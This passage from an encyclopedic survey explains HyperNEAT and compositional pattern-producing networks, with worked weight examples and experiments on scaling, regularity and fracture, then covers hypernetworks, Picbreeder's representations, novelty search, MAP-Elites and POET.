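In a smaller example with invented numbers, five input neurons lie on a line at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and five output neurons lie at the same positions on a second line. Each neuron needs only one coordinate, so the CPPN has two inputs, x1 and x2. Suppose it is a single Gaussian node that receives x1 with a weight of 2 and x2 with a weight of −2, so the genome has two connection genes. The node's output is e^(−4(x1 − x2)²), which depends only on the distance between the two neurons' positions.

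For two neurons at the same position, the CPPN outputs 1, which becomes a weight of 3. At a distance of 0.5 the output is 0.37, which becomes 0.63. At a distance of 1 it is 0.02, which is below the threshold, so there is no connection. Running the CPPN 25 times fills in the whole table.

| Input at | Output at −1 | Output at −0.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
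| −1 | 3.00 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.00 |

With nine neurons on each line, 0.25 apart, the program runs the same CPPN, still encoded by two genes, 81 times and gets 81 weights. Connections between neurons at matching positions again get a weight of 3.00, and those between neurons 0.5 apart again get 0.63. The new distance of 0.25 gives an output of 0.78 and a weight of 2.17. All 25 old weights reappear in the larger table because the five old positions are among the nine new ones.

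If both weights in the CPPN shrink from 2 to 1 in magnitude, every input connects further along the line. But a mutation may change only one weight, and then the CPPN's output no longer depends on distance alone. Gauci and Stanley therefore also tried giving the CPPN the differences between the coordinates as extra inputs. With these inputs, a single gene could set the width of the connections in the example.

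The table is also a picture of a diagonal stripe, with x1 running down and x2 running across. When neurons lie on lines, each end of a connection has one coordinate, so the connection corresponds to a point in a square. When they lie on flat sheets, each end has two coordinates, so the connection corresponds to a point in four-dimensional space. Since each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, these points fill a four-dimensional cube, the hypercube in HyperNEAT's name. Gauci and Stanley's 2010 paper gives the general rule that a pattern of connections in n dimensions is equivalent to a spatial pattern in 2n dimensions.

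Because of this equivalence, functions that draw regular pictures also produce regular wiring. A CPPN that receives x1 only through a Gaussian gives the inputs at x and −x identical outgoing connections. A sine of x1 repeats the same connections at regular intervals. A function of x1 − x2, as in the table, gives each neuron the same local connections as its neighbours, shifted by one place.

### Genome size and computing cost

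The genome's size depends on how complicated the CPPN's function is, and adding neurons to the substrate only means evaluating that function at more points. As with any indirect encoding, exceptions to the pattern require extra genes. Encoding a table of weights with no pattern would generally take about as many numbers as there are weights.

To test how much a useful network can be compressed, Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent instead of evolution to train a small network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection. The labels were strings of binary digits rather than positions in space. With about 2,000 parameters, the small network generated about 600,000 weights for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The generated network was right 94% of the time before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a network trained in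 the usual way. Accuracy fell to 79% when they compressed the weights about a thousandfold.

Computing time grows with the size of the network. If each sheet is a grid of N × N neurons, it has N² neurons and there are N⁴ possible connections, and the program must query the CPPN once for each connection. Gauci and Stanley timed 250,000 queries at 4.64 seconds on a desktop processor of the time. The times below follow from that rate, and the 24 CPPN connections are the average for good solutions in their experiment.

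| Grid on each sheet | Possible connections | Connections in the CPPN | Time to build the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 | 14,641 | 24 | 0.3 seconds |
| 33 × 33 | 1,185,921 | 24 | 22 seconds |
| 55 × 55 | 9,150,625 | 24 | 2.8 minutes |

On a slower processor, they needed 3.2 minutes to build a network with eight million connections and 0.09 seconds to run it on one image. In each evolutionary run, they scored 100 CPPNs in each of 300 generations, for a total of 30,000 networks. Building them all takes a little over two hours on the smallest grid. It would have taken about 67 days on the largest, at 3.2 minutes each, not counting the time to test them. They avoided this by evolving on the small grid and enlarging the best networks afterwards.

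Enlarging a network may fail because it uses values of the function that selection never tested. Suppose the CPPN in the example also added sin(2πx1) to its output. This term is zero at all five original positions, so the 25 weights and the fitness would stay the same. But at the four new positions it is 1 or −1, which would ruin the larger network. Enlargement works only if the function also gives suitable weights between the tested positions, and this has to be checked by experiment in each case.

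### Finding the larger square

Gauci and Stanley tested HyperNEAT on a simple visual task. The input sheet is an image containing two black squares, one three times as wide and tall as the other. The network's answer is the position of the most active neuron on the output sheet, which should be the centre of the larger square. Telling large from small works the same way everywhere in the image, so a rule that repeats across the sheet should do well.

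They evolved the CPPNs on 11 × 11 grids. They tested each network on 75 images, with the small square at 25 evenly spaced positions and, for each position, the large square in three places relative to the small one. Fitness depended on the squared distances between the network's answers and the correct ones. Afterwards they tested the best networks on every placement in which the squares did not overlap.

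For comparison, a reduced version of NEAT that could not add structure evolved the same 14,641 weights directly. Averaged over 20 runs, HyperNEAT was significantly more accurate from generation 45 onward. Its networks also did as well on all placements as on the 75 used during evolution, while the directly encoded networks did significantly worse on the full set after generation 51. Direct encoding can improve a weight only if that weight affects performance on the placements used during evolution, whereas HyperNEAT uses the same few genes to set the weights at tested and untested positions.

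The comparison was an easy test for HyperNEAT. The direct method had 30,000 evaluations to set 14,641 weights, about two per weight, and used the settings chosen for HyperNEAT. The result therefore shows little about what direct encodings could achieve with more computation or better settings. Such and colleagues later evolved networks with far more weights without using a rule to generate the weights. The difference in generalization is better evidence for indirect encoding, because more evaluations on the same 75 images would not have given the direct method any information about the other placements.

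One common solution spread a halo of activity around each black pixel. Suppose the small square is one pixel, the large one is nine, and each black pixel adds 1 to the output neuron at its own position and to the eight around it. The output at the centre of the large square then receives 9, while the output at the small square receives 1. The evolved networks used more connections than this example needs. Gauci and Stanley counted a solution as good if its average error was below 0.25 on a sheet 2 units wide. On average, the good solutions used 12,827 of the 14,641 possible connections, or 88%, so they also connected neurons that were far apart. The CPPNs that generated them had an average of 24 connections, about 534 times fewer.

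Gauci and Stanley then used the same CPPNs to build networks on grids of 33 × 33 and 55 × 55, without further evolution. They reduced the strength of each input in proportion to the size of its cell. Otherwise the outputs would receive far too much input, since a square covers 25 times as many pixels on the finest grid as on the original grid. The example on a line has the same problem. With all inputs on, the middle output receives a total of 4.26 in the network of five and 8.60 in the network of nine.

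With this correction, the networks performed almost as well at the largest size as at the smallest, and the differences were not significant after the second generation. The test covered all valid placements, including many that did not exist on the small grid, so the CPPNs' functions were evidently smooth enough between the original positions for this task. The best CPPNs produced networks averaging 8.3 million connections, which Gauci and Stanley believed were the largest working structures evolutionary computation had produced.

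The eight million connections are easy to overrate, because a programmer could solve the task by blurring the image and picking the darkest point. The large networks do much the same thing, repeating a similar pattern of weights at thousands of positions, and a CPPN with 24 connections was enough to specify it. The experiment does establish that the search found this repetition on its own. Engineers build it into convolutional networks, the standard design for images, by making every position share the same weights, whereas HyperNEAT received only coordinates. Its CPPNs found a way to use distance even without the coordinate differences as extra inputs. CPPNs with those inputs were ahead between generations 38 and 70, after which the two versions performed equally well.

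### Sensors around a robot

The other early experiment was about robot control. In *A Novel Generative Encoding For Exploiting Neural Network Sensor And Output Geometry* (2007), D'Ambrosio and Stanley placed directional sensors around the edge of a simulated robot and arranged the effectors, which move it, to match. To gather food, the robot should move in the direction of whichever sensor detects it. A person looking at the robot can easily see how to do this by connecting each sensor most strongly to the effector that points the same way.

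An ordinary network receives the sensors as one list and the effectors as another, and nothing indicates which of them point in the same direction. With eight of each, evolution using a direct encoding would have to find 64 separate weights. If the substrate gives every sensor and effector a position, one rule can set all the weights, much like the rule based on x1 − x2 in the earlier example. The same rule can wire a robot with more sensors. Stanley and colleagues covered both the food-gathering and visual tasks in their 2009 article and emphasized that the encoding can adapt to new numbers of inputs and outputs without further evolution.

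The designer still has to choose the positions. The directions around a robot form a circle, which the designer can keep in the substrate or unroll into a line. A rule based on distance along the line would treat the first and last sensors as far apart, although they are neighbours on the robot. D'Ambrosio and Stanley tried two placement schemes, neither of which scrambled the robot's geometry, and HyperNEAT found sensible repeating patterns with both. If a designer assigned the positions at random, sensors and effectors that point the same way would have unrelated coordinates, and no short rule would connect them.

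## Where the hypercube encoding worked, where it failed and what followed (2009–2025)

HyperNEAT does worse when inputs and outputs have arbitrary positions on its substrate. Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011) tested this in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* with a simulated walking robot whose sensors and joints either had an orderly layout on the substrate or received random positions in each run. HyperNEAT did significantly better with the orderly layout, whether the positions had one, two or three coordinates. The orderly layout also led to smaller CPPNs.

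A sensible layout does not help if the solution has no pattern. By 2010 HyperNEAT had done well at checkers and at controlling teams of robots, and it had scored higher than any other algorithm on soccer keepaway, a common reinforcement learning test. But researchers had mostly compared indirect with direct encodings on tasks that were highly regular or whose regularity nobody had measured. Clune and colleagues therefore built three tasks whose regularity they could adjust.

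### Turning the regularity down

In the simplest task, evolution had to reproduce a list of 81 target weights. A chosen share of the targets shared the same value, and the rest were random. The direct encoding was again a version of NEAT with fixed wiring.

The direct encoding did equally well at every level of regularity. HyperNEAT's final results were about the same whether 0% or 30% of the targets shared a value, and improved with each 10% increase above that. After 1,000 generations, the direct encoding was still ahead at every level up to 80%. The two tied at 90%, and HyperNEAT did better only when all the targets were identical.

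When 90% of the target weights shared one value, HyperNEAT set every weight to that value within a few generations, but failed to produce the eight or so exceptions over hundreds more. To produce them, a CPPN has to output the same value everywhere in the hypercube except at those unrelated points, and a mutation that corrects one weight tends to disturb others that were already correct.

This task suits direct encodings unusually well, because the best value of each weight doesn't depend on the others. The second task, where the best values do depend on each other, was to copy each of 49 inputs to its own output, which requires switching on 49 of 2,401 connections and leaving the rest off. HyperNEAT won every version at this size, even when inputs were paired with outputs arbitrarily, probably because the pattern "one on, 48 off" still repeats for every input. With arbitrary pairings on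 smaller grids, where this pattern repeats less often, HyperNEAT's lead shrank and it eventually lost.

The third task was to make a simulated four-legged robot travel as far as possible in six seconds. HyperNEAT and the fixed-wiring method each set 800 weights. To reduce the task's regularity, Clune and colleagues gave some of the 12 joints a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees, like a manufacturing fault. They ran each method 50 times per condition and included ordinary NEAT as a second direct encoding. The last column is for HybrID, a hybrid method described below.

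| Faulty joints | HyperNEAT against the direct encodings | HybrID's gain over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ahead of both | 5% |
| 1 | ahead of both | 10% |
| 4 | not significantly ahead of both | 27% |
| 8 | behind the fixed-wiring version | 64% |
| 12 | behind NEAT | 44% |

So errors of at most 2.5 degrees were enough to remove HyperNEAT's lead. On the robot without faults, though, its lead looks larger in the videos than in the scores. HyperNEAT's best gaits were all coordinated, while most of the directly encoded robots stumbled, with some legs pushing against others. When Clune and colleagues removed the six-second limit, only HyperNEAT's robots kept going for more than six seconds on average.

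The order of the legs on the substrate also influenced the gait. In most runs all four legs moved together, whatever the order. But left-right symmetry evolved only when the two left legs were neighbours on the substrate, and front-back symmetry only when the two front legs were. The score rewarded only distance, so the designer had influenced the gait through the layout, perhaps unintentionally.

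### Finishing with a direct encoding

HyperNEAT's decline has two possible explanations. It may be unable to make exceptions to its patterns, or faulty joints may make running harder for any method. The direct encodings also did worse with more faults, so the second explanation is at least partly right.

Clune and colleagues tested the first explanation with HybrID, which runs HyperNEAT for a while, then converts every network in the population into a direct genome and continues evolving. If HyperNEAT's only problem were the difficulty of the task, switching encodings should not help much. It helped on all three tasks, and on the robot the gain was significant with four or more faulty joints. HybrID also beat both direct encodings on every version of the robot, so the HyperNEAT phase had contributed something that direct encoding alone could not easily produce. The direct phase mostly kept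 HyperNEAT's pattern and adjusted individual weights. In one network, the only visible change was a single strong connection.

The experimenters chose the switching point by hand, and the second phase will have the usual difficulty with very large networks. Clune and colleagues suggest that learning during a robot's lifetime could do the refining instead. The problem is common if Helms and Clune are right, in *Improving HybrID*, that most real-world problems are mostly regular with some irregularities.

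### Fractured problems

Van den Berg and Whiteson made a harsher criticism two years later in *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT* (2013). They took several benchmarks on which HyperNEAT had done well and looked for the smallest CPPN that could solve each one. None needed more than one hidden node. The required patterns were about as simple as the single Gaussian that wired the lines of neurons in the earlier example. When van den Berg and Whiteson made the tasks harder, HyperNEAT failed on every variant that needed a more complex solution.

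They attributed the failures to fracture, meaning that the correct action changes abruptly when the situation changes slightly. For example, a driver may have to brake at one point on the road and accelerate a metre further on. Even modest fracture required quite complex CPPNs, which HyperNEAT had difficulty finding. On this view, the irregular targets on which HyperNEAT failed in 2011 are an extreme case of fracture, and HyperNEAT also has difficulty with much milder cases.

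Stanley, Clune and several colleagues replied the same year with a technical report titled *CPPNs Effectively Encode Fracture*. CPPNs can produce abrupt changes, as the sharp outlines in many evolved pictures show. Both claims can be true, because van den Berg and Whiteson's failures are evidence about whether a search guided by a score will find a complicated pattern, which is a separate question from whether a CPPN can represent it.

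### Evolving the layout, the wiring and the learning rule

*Hyperneat* (2014), a review of the method's first five years, describes extensions to it, several of which let evolution determine features that the original method had fixed.

A designer using HyperNEAT can usually see where sensors and outputs belong, but has little basis for placing the hidden neurons between them. Risi and Stanley's ES-HyperNEAT (ES stands for "evolvable substrate", not "evolution strategies") derives these positions from the CPPN. The program fixes one end of a connection and treats the CPPN's outputs for all possible other ends as a picture. It divides the picture into quarters and keeps subdividing wherever the values differ. It then places neurons where the picture varies, since a uniform region has little detail for extra neurons to capture.

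In the original HyperNEAT, one CPPN output sets both the strength of a connection and, through a threshold, whether it exists. A pattern that is good for strengths may be bad for wiring, so Verbancsics and Stanley added a second output that only switches connections on or off. They could also start evolution with a CPPN that favoured short connections, which made modular networks easier to evolve.

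Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, had the CPPN produce learning rules as well as weights. In one version it outputs four extra numbers for each connection, η, A, B and C. While the network runs, the weight changes at each step by

Δw = η(A·x·y + B·x + C·y)

where x and y are the activities of the neurons at the two ends. With A = 1 and B = C = 0, this is the simple Hebbian rule. Because the four numbers depend on position, one part of a network can learn quickly while another hardly changes. In a more general version, the CPPN is itself the learning rule. It receives the positions, the two activities and the current weight, and outputs the change. The program then has to run the CPPN for every connection at every time step.

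The test was a T-shaped maze with a large reward in one arm and a small one in the other. The rewards sometimes swapped places, so the robot had to remember where it had last found the large one. The simple Hebbian rule failed to solve the task. The four-number version solved it after 141 generations on average and the general version after 89, but the difference was not significant.

A harder maze had four kinds of reward. The robot's colour sensor registered them as 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, and their values were low, high, low and high, so no single cut-off separated good rewards from bad. The general version solved this maze in 19 of 20 runs, and the four-number version could not solve it. The network had no hidden neurons, and adding some might have let the four-number version succeed. The network also had only 12 connections, so the experiment showed that a CPPN can encode useful learning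 rules but did not test them in a large network.

### Atari, and generators trained by gradient

*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman, Miikkulainen and Stone, 2014) tested HyperNEAT more broadly, comparing it with NEAT, CMA-ES and simple weight evolution on 61 Atari games. Networks received either a compact description of the objects on the screen, the raw pixels, or noise as a control. The direct encodings worked best with the compact description, while HyperNEAT was the method that scaled to raw pixels. Such and colleagues later evolved directly encoded networks that could also play from pixels, so an indirect encoding turned out to be unnecessary when each run could use a billion frames.

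The idea of one network generating another's weights then moved into gradient training. In *HyperNetworks* (2016), Ha, Dai and Le trained a small network to produce the weights of a larger one and noted the resemblance to HyperNEAT. For an image classifier, their generator receives a short list of learned numbers for each layer, in place of coordinates, and outputs that layer's weights. Every generated weight W is a differentiable function of the generator's parameters θ, so the slope of the error L follows from the chain rule:

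∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂W)(∂W/∂θ)

Backpropagation can compute this sum over all the generated weights, so the generator, unlike HyperNEAT's CPPN, doesn't have to be evolved. The image classifiers had fewer trained parameters but were somewhat less accurate. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, came close to the best results of the time on several tasks when hypernetworks generated their weights.

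Work on such encodings continues, as in the 2024 genomic-bottleneck experiment of Shuvaev and colleagues. Other researchers have evolved rules for growing a network from a few neurons. Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI published in 2025, uses a hypernetwork to turn a written task description into a small set of adjustments to a language model.

No frontier model is publicly known to get its main weights from a CPPN, a hypernetwork or any similar generator. Developers disclose little about their largest models, so such a model could exist, but in the published designs, training adjusts the weights directly. These designs reuse weights, for example by applying the same ones at every position in a text, but engineers chose that regularity, as they did in convolutional networks.

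### Picbreeder

CPPNs had their most surprising success with pictures. The website Picbreeder let visitors breed CPPN images by choosing the parents, as Stanley had done in his early experiments. It showed 15 pictures at a time and used a variant of NEAT to produce the next 15. Visitors could also continue from pictures others had bred.

The visitors had no common target. Most CPPNs draw shapeless blobs, yet the visitors found thousands of recognisable images, including skulls, butterflies and apples. They often found them by changing goals along the way. For example, someone whose egg mutated into something like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

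The networks behind these pictures were easy to vary in sensible ways. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found in 2018 that a single weight often controlled a feature a person would want to change. One weight changed the size of an apple, for example, and another changed the angle of its stem. A network can draw an apple without being organized this way, and nobody on the site could see the weights.

### One skull, two networks

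In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) asked whether gradient training would build the same picture in the same way. They took the CPPN that draws Picbreeder's skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a copy of that architecture from random weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient training, to give the right colour at every pixel. The skull drawn by the trained network looks identical to the original.

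The only inputs are a pixel's coordinates, so each neuron's activity over all possible inputs can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the comparison unusually complete. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The SGD network's neurons show irregular patches and fine stripes that hardly resemble a skull, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

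Changing one weight at a time also affects the two networks differently. In the bred network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the SGD network, such changes smear or break up the face.

Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, such as separate machinery for each half of a symmetrical face. (The fractured problems of 2013 are a different idea.) "Entangled" means features that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They hypothesise that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations in large models as well as small ones.

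Looking at neurons one by one would not reveal whether the SGD network contained the same orderly features spread over combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations, and changed the weights in random directions. The SGD network still looked disorderly, and the bred network still varied in meaningful ways.

### How far the skull can be extended

The skull shows that a perfect output reveals little about how a network produces it. Extending the hypothesis to language models is much harder to justify. The SGD network was trained on one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded being able to draw another. Training a network to draw thousands of different skulls might favor storing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. The bred networks are also an unrepresentative sample, since people chose their ancestors at every step and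 probably liked symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence of fracture in language models comes partly from inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which may mean that it had unified its arithmetic or only that it had seen more examples. The error could also have come from misreading the question rather than from the addition. Studies of the computation inside models are better evidence. Researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly through a rough estimate of the total, and others found that a network trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules of thumb. These are signs of fracture, but they don't show how common or harmful it is.

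Two of the original four authors have since tested one possible harm, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones (Lehman and Stanley, 2026, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*). They retrained each skull network on only the part of the image around the mouth, opening the mouth in small steps and then closing it, for 30 cycles. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the SGD network gradually ruined it, even though they had searched for the SGD settings that caused the least forgetting. The bred networks also forgot less on three other tasks, with butterflies and an apple.

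These tests favoured the bred networks, because Lehman and Stanley made the targets by changing a single weight in them. They therefore used an image-editing program to make new targets with a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The bred skull network again forgot less in the long run. Its advantage appeared within 14 to 26 cycles when measured by a program that compares the content of images. It took 26 to 67 cycles to appear in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, because the bred network had shifted the outlines of the whole face early on. Some of the edited targets they tried worked better than others.

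The advantage also depends on what the network has to learn. When the target was an X painted across one side of the skull, the bred network forgot badly too. In a simpler experiment, Lehman and Stanley hand-built a network to compute |x|, with its symmetry stored once. The network kept that symmetry when they changed the slope in small steps, but retraining it on a sawtooth made it forget more than the SGD networks did. Orderly networks seem to resist forgetting when the new task fits their existing order. HyperNEAT similarly did well on regular problems but could not make exceptions.

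### What made the bred networks orderly

NEAT alone doesn't explain the difference. When Woolley and Stanley used it in 2011 to evolve CPPNs toward particular Picbreeder images, with a score in place of human choices, the networks came out much larger than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients. They also point to the order of discovery, since the skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and every later feature was built on that symmetry. The SGD network was trained to reproduce the skull from the start.

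Gradient training may be able to produce some of this order without any breeding. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network learns its task while keeping its activity easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. With this addition, gradient training produced a butterfly image from a network whose hidden neurons match the butterfly's symmetry much better.

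They also tried it on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learning division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule only much later. The median run reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps, not counting the training of the autoencoder. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote this paper, so independent tests would be valuable. Sheppard and colleagues cite early work by others on measuring and improving the order inside such networks. If their result holds up on larger models, a search without a target would be one way, among others, to get orderly networks.

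## Search without a fixed goal (2008–2024)

Picbreeder succeeded without a common target. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley asked whether setting a goal in advance is itself harmful. On some problems, doing so prevents the search from ever reaching the goal.

### Scores that lead the wrong way

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a finger trap to illustrate deception, which occurs when a score leads a search away from the steps it needs. The trap is a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls both fingers outward. To get free, the wearer has to push the fingers together first, which looks like a move in the wrong direction.

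Teaching a two-legged robot to walk has the same difficulty. Nearly all early networks make the robot fall over. A network that swings the legs has part of what walking requires, but the robot may still fall sooner than one that lunges forward. If fitness is the distance travelled, selection favors the network that lunges. The network that swings the legs is a stepping stone, a step that leads to a solution without resembling one.

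Designers can reward the stepping stones they know about, for instance by first hanging the robot from a string so that it can't fall, but they usually don't know which stepping stones lead to an ambitious goal. NEAT's species give unusual networks some protection, but every species still has to raise its fitness or die out.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm doesn't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Searches guided by fitness fail on deceptive problems by definition, so the useful question is whether some other search succeeds on them.

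### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed selecting candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they are to the goal. The designer first chooses a list of numbers to describe what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it stopped, so two networks with very different weights count as behaving the same way if their robots stop in the same place.

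The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. In an invented example with k = 3, earlier robots stopped 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 metres along a corridor. A new robot that stops at 3.5 metres is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.83. One that stops at 12 metres is 7, 8 and 8 metres from its neighbours and has a novelty of 7.67. Even if the goal is at 0 metres, behind a wall, the robot at 12 metres is the one that gets to reproduce. Once several more robots have stopped near 12 metres, that spot no longer earns much.

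The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates whose novelty was above a threshold when they appeared. Without the archive, a population could leave a region and later be rewarded for returning to it. The program lowers the threshold by 5% when 2,500 evaluations pass without an addition to the archive, and raises it by 20% when more than four candidates enter in that time. NEAT otherwise runs as usual, with novelty in place of fitness, and the program uses the goal only to determine when to stop.

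The test robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. For comparison, ordinary NEAT gave robots higher fitness the closer they finished to the goal, and a third version of NEAT selected parents at random. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the harder one required the robot to move through areas of much lower fitness. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations per maze.

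| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Chance | 21 | not reported | 4 |

On the hard maze, NEAT did no better when selecting for fitness than when selecting at random. With the same settings, it solved the maze almost every time when selecting for novelty, so the fitness score caused the failures.

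In 2011 Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison with a simulated walking robot. Its network had only two inputs, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground. They described the robot's behaviour by its position at each of 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best robots walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. About 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

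In both experiments, the designers gave novelty search some indirect help by describing behaviour in terms of places, since the goal was itself a place or a distance. Early walkers all fall near the start, so getting far away was probably one of the surest ways to be novel. When Lehman and Stanley instead described each maze robot only by its fitness, so that all robots equally far from the goal counted as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

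### Room to wander

One objection to search without a goal is that it will get lost among endless trivial differences. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could leave. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by stopping at another spot in the empty space outside. Fitness-based search did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

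Lehman and Stanley also lengthened the behaviour description to 400 numbers by recording the robot's position 200 times per trial. With the walls back in place, novelty search did about as well as before. The length of the description apparently matters less than whether the task makes novelty hard to achieve. Inside the walls, a robot must learn to steer before it can reach new places. They also credit NEAT, which tries small networks first and so produces simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

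Another limitation is that novelty search does not reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. Lehman and Stanley suggested fine-tuning its best results with an ordinary search. Other researchers selected for novelty and performance together.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, kept the variety but let candidates compete with others that behave alike. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), works as follows:

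1. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells.
2. The program tests some random genomes and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the occupant, sometimes with crossover.
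4. It tests the copy and finds its cell. The copy moves in if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the occupant. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of time or has filled enough of the grid.

The grid below shows the speeds of some invented robots in metres per second, before and after three such mutations.

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
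|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.6 | empty → 0.2 |
| Medium height | 0.9 | empty | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Tall | empty | 0.5 | empty |

First, a copy of the 0.6 robot is short and heavy, with a speed of 0.2. It is the slowest robot on the grid, but its cell was empty, so it stays. Next, a copy of the 0.9 robot has a speed of 0.8 and falls in the same height and weight class as its parent. The program discards it because its parent is faster, even though it is faster than every robot in the other cells. Finally, a copy of the 0.2 robot is taller and reaches 0.7, so it replaces the 0.3 robot in that cell.

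A search for speed alone would have discarded the 0.2 robot and never produced its fast descendant. Mouret and Clune call this kind of move between cells goal switching. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did. Their paper was an early draft, and they described its experimental data as preliminary.

The grid is practical only with a few features. Six features with five ranges each give 15,625 cells, while twenty such features would give about 95 trillion. Filling even a modest grid takes many evaluations. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledged this in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* and proposed reducing the number of evaluations by using what the genomes of good candidates have in common.

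### A robot that adapts to damage

A map of many different solutions is useful when the best one stops working. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues applied this idea to a real six-legged robot. They simulated millions of gaits in advance, described each by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, and produced a map of about 13,000 gaits.

When the robot slows down, its program picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures the speed. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. For example, if a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the program lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. The program stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any other gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

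| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait chosen from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After damage, the robot typically needed about one minute and eight trials to find a working gait. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it could not adapt. A more informative baseline used the same kind of trial and error without the map, searching directly among the 36 numbers that define a gait, and it found no working gait. The map's features could also be chosen fairly arbitrarily, since six drawn at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

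### POET: evolving the problems too

MAP-Elites can fill its grid, and a search in a maze can run out of new places to stop. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried to avoid such limits by evolving the tasks along with the networks that solve them. The tasks were obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The courses began as level ground and could gain gaps, stumps and rough terrain.

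POET pairs every course with its own network. It repeatedly mutates existing courses to make new ones, trains each network on its own course, and periodically tries networks on other courses. A network from another course replaces the current one if it does better, either immediately or after training on the new course. This is another form of goal switching, in which networks move between courses instead of cells.

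New courses have to pass a minimal criterion, which is a pass-or-fail test. Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from an earlier method by Brant and Stanley, in which a maze survived if at least one network could solve it, and a network survived if it could solve at least one maze. That rule deletes a maze slightly beyond the current networks, even if a little training would be enough to solve it. POET accepts a course if current networks look likely to improve on it or solve it with training. The course should be challenging, but not so hard that every small change to a network scores equally badly.

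Wang and colleagues trained the networks with Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy, though they expected other reinforcement learning methods to work too. POET invented and solved varied, difficult courses in a single run. The same evolution strategy failed on the hardest of these courses when Wang and colleagues trained new networks on them directly, and also when they built up to them through a series of gradually harder courses. POET did worse without transfers between courses.

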